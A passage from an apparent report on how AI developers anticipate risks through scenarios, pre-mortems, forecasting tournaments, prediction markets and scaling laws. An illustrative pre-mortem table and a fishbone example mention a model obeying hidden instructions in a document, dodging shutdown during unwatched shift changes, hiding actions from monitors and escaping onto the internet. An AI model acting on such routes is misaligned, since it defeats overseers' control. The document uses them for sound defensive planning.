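More worryingly, the morning session made an expert's advice on a 30-year project depend partly on which scenario they had been randomly assigned. When experts changed their minds about an investment that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the investment looked wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% of all changes. A developer that circulates a single vivid scenario among its staff could sway their judgement in the same way, whether or not the scenario is likely.

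Scenarios also had the least effect on people who were already certain. In the first workshop, experts changed 36% of the judgements they had been most confident about and almost 70% of the rest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since someone at the top of the scale can't become more confident.

In the third workshop, 27 experts considered 13 types of infrastructure and chose for each between four options, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside. The least flexible option's share of answers fell from 65% to 50% over the day, a drop of about two choices per expert. Phadnis and colleagues treated the 351 answers as independent in their significance tests, although only 27 people gave them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They also had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

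More flexibility isn't always safer. A developer that puts off deciding whether to build a misuse filter may not have one when it needs it.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on whether they are presented as a gain or a loss. It also raised students' ratings of their own decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

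Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closer to an objective measure by using a business game in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had served a player very well. That is discouraging for any company on a long run of success, though a game with a known winning strategy is much simpler than a real market.

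The wording of the exercise matters too. In their 2025 experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues gave 264 people recruited online a diagram of forces affecting British house prices and the current median price of £264,244. They then asked participants for a high and a low median price a year later that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The average gap between the two prices was as follows.

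| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

The word "plausible" produced a range of estimates little wider than "probable" did, which weakens the case for a method that relies on plausibility to stretch people's thinking. In a parallel question about Covid deaths, the difference between the two words' effects was too small to distinguish from chance. "Surprising" widened the range for both questions, partly because people asked for a more extreme number will supply one. The experiment did not test whether the wider ranges were more accurate. Still, a question about what would be surprising is easy to add when writing a threat model.

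Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does scenario planning affect performance?*, found that firms using scenario planning grew faster, earned higher returns on capital and were more profitable. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may simply be more likely to do scenario planning, and the study's design can't rule this out.

None of this evidence shows that scenarios make forecasts more accurate. Scenarios do seem to change people's minds and make them somewhat more willing to keep options open. People's confidence rose in some studies, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest. An AI developer can reasonably use scenarios to find responses worth preparing, but they are a poor way to predict when a danger will arrive.

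### Whether experiments suit scenario planning

Some management researchers doubt that experiments can test scenario planning. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. On this view, any benefit of a scenario exercise comes from weeks of argument among people who know the business and each other, so we can learn almost nothing from an afternoon experiment with students.

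Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, accept much of the premise but reject the conclusion. They compare scenario planning to treating a disease with several causes. A doctor might prescribe both a drug and social support, and researchers would test each alone and then both together, even if they expected the combination to do more than the separate effects added up. Similarly, researchers could test one stage of a scenario exercise without claiming to have tested all of it.

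They also judge that no scenario experiment has had both a random sample of the people who would use the technique and random assignment to groups. The first is needed to generalise the results, and the second to compare the groups fairly. Students are easy to recruit but don't run companies, and some of Schoemaker's questions were about matters such as the number of medals won at a coming Olympics.

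Derbyshire and colleagues count both the Phadnis workshops and an experiment of their own as failures to reproduce Schoemaker's result. Counting the workshops is a little unfair to Schoemaker, because they measured confidence in a recommendation rather than the width of an estimated range. Someone can become much less sure what oil will cost in 2050 but remain just as sure that a port needs a new rail link.

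The complexity objection explains why an experiment might miss a real benefit, but it gives no reason to think the benefit exists. Case studies are the usual alternative to experiments. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the literature for being full of apparent successes, which don't show when the technique fails, and recommends studying failures carefully. Derbyshire and colleagues would like to see an experiment run inside a real company and repeated in several others. An AI developer could run one by having some of its safety teams use scenarios, then comparing the dangers each team lists with what later testing finds.

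### Horizon scanning

A horizon scan usually begins with many people each submitting developments that few others have noticed. The group scores the submissions, discusses the most promising, scores them again in private and publishes a shortlist. The reasoning is that people who read different things will together notice more than any one of them would, and that private scoring stops senior members from deciding the result.

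Testing horizon scanning is slow, because researchers must wait years to learn which developments mattered. In 2009, a conservation panel led by the zoologist William Sutherland chose 15 issues that could affect the natural world but had received little attention, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat, the loss of oxygen from the oceans and the spread of invasive lionfish. In a rare check, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what had happened to each issue. Some, most obviously microplastics, had become major public concerns, while others had developed much less.

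Microplastics were a success for the panel, but specialists had known about them since at least 2004, when the marine biologist Richard Thompson and colleagues published a widely read paper on them. The scan helped carry a warning from a small group of researchers to a larger audience, which is probably what scanning does best. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if its security staff learned early about a technique that a few academics had just described.

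Looking back at one list is only a partial test of horizon scanning. The panel gave no probabilities, so its calibration can't be scored. There was also no comparison group, such as conservationists who simply kept reading the journals. Nor does checking the listed issues show which ones the panel missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of the 15 issues became important and that 24 important issues arose in that decade. Then 40% of the list proved important, but the list included only 25% of the important issues. Tracing the listed issues is enough to calculate the first figure, but the second requires someone to list the decade's important developments without looking at the original scan.

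Timescale is another problem for AI companies. A conservation panel that spots a threat ten years early has done very well, but an AI developer may release several models in a year, so a warning about "the next few years" does little to help it decide which model needs a new safeguard.

### Pre-mortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem as a way to find faults in a plan before starting it. The leader tells the team to assume that the plan has failed. Each person writes down reasons for the failure alone, and then they take turns reading them out. The team picks the most serious reasons and changes the plan. Klein thinks this makes it acceptable to voice doubts, because someone who would look disloyal for criticising the plan can look clever for explaining its failure.

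Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, tested the pre-mortem on 178 people who read a plan for handling a swine flu epidemic. They randomly assigned participants to do a pre-mortem, critique the plan, list its pros and cons, list only its cons, or do none of these. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought, and the experiment did not test whether the plan would have failed or whether people could have repaired it.

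Articles on pre-mortems often cite a 30% gain in the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. The figure comes from a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article by Klein, which credits it to Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), *Back to the Future*. In that study, participants explained events that were set in the past or the future and presented as certain or merely possible. They gave fuller and more concrete explanations when the event was certain, while its place in time made little difference. The study did not test pre-mortems or check the explanations against what later happened, so it can't support a claim about *correct* reasons. It does suggest that the useful part of the pre-mortem instruction is "the plan has failed", and that imagining oneself in the future adds little.

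Better evidence that listing objections helps comes from an older experiment on general-knowledge questions, which had known answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and stating how likely it was to be right. This made people's confidence match their accuracy more closely. In a follow-up, listing reasons against the chosen answer helped more than listing reasons for it. This supports the logic of a pre-mortem, although answering a quiz question is very different from judging a plan that a team has spent months on.

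Suppose a developer plans to let a new model read its internal documents and run commands on some of its servers. Eight people who each know part of the plan meet for an hour to hold a pre-mortem. The chair asks them to imagine that six months have passed and the company has had to cut off the model's access after a serious failure. They might suggest reasons like these for the failure.

| Reason for the failure | Change to the plan | What the meeting can't settle |
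|---|---|---|
| The model's account had an old administrator's permissions | Create a new account with only the permissions the work needs | Whether the model would try to get around the limits |
| A document contained hidden instructions, and the model obeyed them | Require approval before the model sends anything outside the company | How often the model obeys such instructions |
| It happened on a Saturday, and nobody on duty could cut the access | Name two people for every shift and rehearse a shutdown | Whether they would notice in time |
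| Staff approved the model's requests without reading them | Ask for fewer approvals and check a sample | How many harmful requests a tired reviewer would catch |

Somebody already knew each reason. The engineer knew about the old permissions but assumed that a colleague had dealt with them, and the night-shift manager had never been asked. A pre-mortem is good at collecting such knowledge and takes only an hour. It can't supply knowledge that nobody has, so, like a threat model, it can miss an emergent capability such as a new way of hiding actions from the monitoring software. The last column requires red-teaming and other tests of the model itself.

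A long list can also give people false confidence that it is complete. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved the probability of those causes to "other", but they moved very little of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* sums up this result as "out of sight is out of mind". The eight people in the example may also think they have covered everything, so the chair would do well to ask what kinds of failure nobody present would know about.

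### What AI developers were advised to adopt

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, published in July 2023, two months before Anthropic released the first safety framework, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 and recommended ten, including scenario analysis, for companies trying to build AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Horizon scanning and pre-mortems appear neither among the ten nor in their appendix of rejected techniques.

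Koessler and Schuett recommended techniques similar to horizon scanning and pre-mortems. They strongly recommended the Delphi technique, in which experts give forecasts anonymously, see each other's reasoning and revise, much as a horizon-scanning panel scores its issues twice. They also recommended the fishbone method, in which analysts start from an undesired event and work back to its causes by repeatedly asking how it might occur. They suggest using it, for example, to ask how a model could avoid being shut down during a test, including whether there are moments, such as a change of shift, when nobody is watching it. A pre-mortem on the same test would involve many of the same questions.

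They advised writing several scenarios, covering periods from a few months to several years, and including emergencies such as a leaked model or one that escapes onto the internet. They suggested that a company could then watch for events that match a dangerous scenario and treat them as a warning. But they acknowledged that there is little evidence that scenarios written this way come true, and said companies should not rely on them as predictions.

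Koessler and Schuett looked for techniques that cover harm to society as well as to the company, account for rare disasters and combine different kinds of expertise. They did not require experimental proof that a technique improves anticipation, and very few would have qualified if they had. They expected the ten they chose to be insufficient without direct tests of what models can do, and warned that adopting a technique may be easier and cheaper than acting on its results.

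By 2026, developers were doing similar work under other names. OpenAI's process for listing severe risks is a form of horizon scanning, and a threat model is a kind of scenario. There is little public evidence that developers hold explicit scenario workshops or pre-mortems, and little evidence of how well these work. A developer could produce some with little effort by keeping dated notes from every pre-mortem and, a year later, counting the incidents that were predicted, the incidents that weren't, and the predicted failures that never happened.

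## How well people have forecast AI capabilities

Forecasting tournaments produce a dated record, which scenario exercises and pre-mortems usually lack. People put probabilities on events, and the organisers later check what happened. Enough questions about AI have now resolved to show that forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI models' test scores would rise. However, they overestimated how much AI models would help novices in one laboratory experiment.

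### How tournaments collect, score and combine forecasts

A tournament question needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer, as in "Will an AI system reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" For a yes-or-no question, forecasters give a probability. For a quantity, such as a test score in 2030, they often give a median and a range, with a 25% chance that the true value falls below the range and a 25% chance that it falls above.

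The Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, rewards honesty. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

What forecasters report affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when they report what they believe, so exaggerating worsens their expected score.

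Organisers then combine the forecasts, usually by taking the median or the mean. For the mean there is an exact rule:

score of the mean forecast = mean of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. The squared error of their mean forecast, 50%, is 0.25. The improvement of 0.06 equals the variance of their forecasts, so it comes entirely from their disagreement. If all three had said 20%, averaging would have gained nothing, because it can't correct an error that every forecaster shares.

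### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that organisations can improve forecasting comes from a tournament on world politics that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began in 2011. Five university-based groups competed over two years, including the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) tested three ways to make the project's forecasters more accurate, and all three helped.

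The first was training in probability, which taught people to start from how often similar things had happened before and to average estimates when they had several. The second was teamwork, which let forecasters share information and argue about their reasons. The third was tracking, in which the project identified the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom Tetlock and his collaborators called superforecasters, and put them together in elite teams.

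Tracking forecasters' accuracy is useful only if their skill lasts. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time, which luck alone would not produce. The better forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to have higher cognitive ability and more political knowledge.

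An AI developer could copy all three methods cheaply. But the tournament's questions were about world politics, where forecasters can usually compare an election, war or treaty with earlier ones. They have much less to compare with an ability that no AI model has yet shown.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were specialists. Over four months, they answered forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament's four stages to encourage participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that helped others do the same. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month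 before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities the two groups had given to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
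| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters more so. However, the four results are not independent evidence, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four.

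The specialists' better record on AI may not reflect better knowledge. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. The specialists' forecast for capturing carbon dioxide from the air was also less accurate than the superforecasters'. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress in their own subject than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

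Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and continuing the current trend. Even the median did no better than the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A trend line costs almost nothing to produce, so a developer that pays for expert forecasts should still compare them with one.

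### The monthly panel

In a later project, the institute asks forecasters about AI every month, so they can learn from their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

So far the panel has repeated the error of 2022 on at least two measures. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model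 had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but such a short test exaggerates the size of the error.

The second measure comes from METR, which estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The best result was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

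Mathematics is a more dramatic example, and it also shows how much forecasts depend on a question's wording. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems with a $1 million prize each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up".

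The forecasters who thought this unlikely by 2027 will probably still score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noted that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. A proof announced in September 2026 can't meet the rule before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% should earn a nearly perfect score of 0.0004. Someone who gave 50% because they expected AI to find a proof by 2027 would score 0.25, despite having understood the technology better than most of the panel.

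Mayland read the question correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat his 2% as a forecast of what AI could do. A developer deciding when to prepare a safeguard needs to know when AI will have the ability, which may be years before an official body recognises it.

### Two opposite mistakes about biology

The most worrying late forecast is about viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change if AI models gained particular abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

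In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the biosecurity risk in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match virologists. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched virologists by April 2025. The paper says that some of the abilities in the study arrived within months of the survey. A company that had planned its safeguards around the forecast would have introduced them about five years late.

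The forecasters may not have known how good the newest models were. Anyone with access to a model can find out its score on a test in an afternoon, which isn't possible for a question like whether a war will start. In this case, testing the latest model was much more informative than surveying 68 well-qualified people.

Forecasts of a later experiment erred in the opposite direction. In a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 forecasters predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

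| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages are about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the virologists' forecast of 40%. Their forecast for the group without AI was also far too high, so they may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner.

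These two results are compatible, because an AI model can answer a virologist's question correctly while a novice using it fails to ask the right question or spoils the cells. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if it were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because the forecasters assumed slow improvement from models that were already a year old.

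### Forecasts by the developers themselves

Developers can underestimate AI progress even though their access to unfinished models should help them forecast better than outside panels. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. Ten months later, its own agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The statement for 2026 was literally true, since a system that can make a large discovery can presumably make a small one, but anyone who used it to judge the pace of progress would have been about two years behind.

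Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer. In January 2025 he said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might do so within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was nearly right about the date, but OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, announced the solution. Mayland called Hassabis's remark the biggest influence on his own forecast and was surprised that other panellists had not given it more weight.

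Neither statement came with a probability, and two remarks are too few to show whether developers' forecasts are usually early or late. Executives also have reasons to sound confident to investors or modest to regulators, so what they say in public may differ from what their staff expect.

Google DeepMind took a more systematic approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), hiring outside professional forecasters to predict when AI models would reach particular results on the company's own tests of dangerous abilities. This has two advantages over asking when human-level AI will arrive: the company can check the answer by running the test, and the forecasters don't work for the people who want to release the model. But if the company replaces the test before a model passes it, nobody can score the forecast.

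### Prediction markets inside firms

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group treat the event as about 30% likely. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about a million resolved contracts on four platforms, found that market prices matched how often events happened, even early on, when little information was available.

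A market inside a company has fewer traders, and they may have a stake in the outcome beyond their trades. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, the carmaker Ford and a third, unnamed firm. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the firms' own experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. The clearest flaw at Google was optimism, as employees overpaid for contracts on outcomes that would be good for the company. The flaws generally shrank over time, because experienced and successful traders bet against them and weaker traders left.

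Despite such results, firms have been slow to adopt these markets and have often let them lapse. One reason is that someone has to write questions and keep colleagues interested when the stakes are small. The economist Robin Hanson, who has advised firms on prediction markets, also blames office politics. For example, a manager who has promised a product by June gains nothing from a market price that shows colleagues a 20% chance of meeting that date.

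The same conflict would arise at an AI developer whose staff traded on whether the next model would show a dangerous capability in an early-warning test before its planned release. A high price could give safety staff time to prepare, and the market would reflect the doubts of engineers whom nobody had asked. But the optimism found at Google would be dangerous if employees saw a clean safety result as the good outcome and so set the price too low. Some traders could also influence the result through their work on the model.

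AI forecasting programs may reduce the need to keep people interested. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. A developer could therefore ask such programs hundreds of questions about its next model without persuading anyone to trade.

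Several AI forecasters may be worth little more than one, though. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, then averaging leaves this share of the error variance:

*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

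Averaging three forecasts with independent errors reduces the error variance to a third of a single forecast's, but only to 85% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77. Newer models' errors may be less correlated, but if the models have all learned from the same writing about AI, they may share its mistakes about what AI will soon be able to do.

### Whether forecasters can correct a known bias

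If a panel keeps guessing too low, the obvious remedy is to raise its forecasts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that events the panel gave a 10% chance happened 40% of the time. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9 and a 40% chance is odds of 6 to 9, so multiplying the panel's odds by six corrects the error. The same correction would raise a new forecast of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to odds of 6 to 4, or 60%.

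Adjusting forecasts for past errors requires a long record of similar questions, which AI forecasting lacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters may also correct themselves, in which case an outside adjustment would correct for the same error twice. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the monthly panel's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs more.

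Forecasters who expect to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecaster's dates should move earlier about as often as later. A single move earlier is no sign of bias, because forecasters should respond to news, but forecasts of when AI will match humans across most work have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates over five years. In the largest expert survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart. This suggests that forecasters have been slow to learn from their errors, though the evidence is weaker because surveys and markets influence each other.

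Developers therefore have good reason to plan for AI to reach a given test score earlier than their experts expect. The same adjustment would not improve every forecast, because the forecasts for Active Site's novices were already too high.

### From test scores to harm

A forecast of harm combines at least two judgements, how likely an ability is and how much danger it would add:

P(harm) = P(ability) × P(harm if ability) + P(no ability) × P(harm if no ability)

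The experts put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if an AI model can match the virologists. If they saw a 10% chance of a model doing so in time to matter, and put the risk at 0.17% otherwise, their overall estimate would be about 0.3%, close to the one they gave. Once a model has the ability, the same beliefs imply a risk of 1.5%. A mistake about timing can therefore make a forecast of harm five times too low, even if the forecaster is right about how dangerous the ability would be.

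The 1.5% could also be wrong, and waiting will not settle the matter, because such an epidemic should happen about once in 330 years at 0.3% a year and about once in 67 years at 1.5%. A developer also can't simply trust the people who were best at shorter-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The most accurate fifth of those who forecast the laboratory trial put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, which is a small difference given how widely individuals disagreed.

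Conditional forecasts are more useful to a developer because they link a danger to something it can test for or change. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Even if both numbers are too high, the comparison gives a developer a reason to build those protections before a model reaches that level. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still an open question whether AI forecasters can make such judgements well.

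The monthly panel has also begun to forecast harm directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Most of these forecasts will take years to check, but the forecast of cybercrime losses in 2026 can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The experts expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's total includes every kind of online fraud, whether or not it involves AI, so even an accurate forecast would not show how much of the increase AI had caused.

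## Predicting what the next model will be able to do

Outside forecasters have to guess how fast AI models will improve, but a developer can train a few small models, measure them and extend the curve to a large one. This method predicts a quantity called loss very well, but it predicts abilities, which are what safety staff need to know about, much less well.

### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. If the model assigns probability *p* to the correct token, its loss on that token is −log *p*, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is its average loss on text it has not seen.

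A scaling law describes how loss *L* falls as the developer uses more compute *C*, the number of calculations in the training run:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the run, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates *E*, *A* and *α* from small runs. Subtracting *E* and taking logarithms gives a straight line, which is easy to extend:

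log(*L* − *E*) = log *A* − *α* log *C*

If *α* is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 11%, and a ten-thousandfold increase cuts it by 37%. A more detailed law, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* takes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues, separates the model's number of parameters *N* from the amount of training data *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

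The best-known public success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, using models trained with no more than about a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, after leaving out the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. Those predictions were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

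The same report describes a task whose trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether taking it was a good decision, even when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models had been doing worse, apparently because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors, so anyone who extrapolated the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

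### Why loss does not settle abilities

Companies normally keep their loss figures secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve and agreed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). But developers then put the model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and completed tasks, and pretraining loss can't measure what the model gains from this.

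Figures in an account of the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), show the size of that gap. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
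| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was weaker. OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

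Loss has also become harder to forecast. A scaling law holds for one training method, and developers keep changing the method. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, but the actual fall was about 0.12. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text, although Mowshowitz doubts that in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Capability indices sped up much less, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on why.

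Developers can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, and if the recent pace continued, OpenAI would need about two and a half to four months to reach that range. This forecast gives a safety team an approximate date but almost no detail about the capabilities, so the team couldn't use it to decide which safeguard to build.

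Loss would probably become less informative if companies had to keep it above some limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite loss on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, as one measure among several.

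### The dispute over emergence

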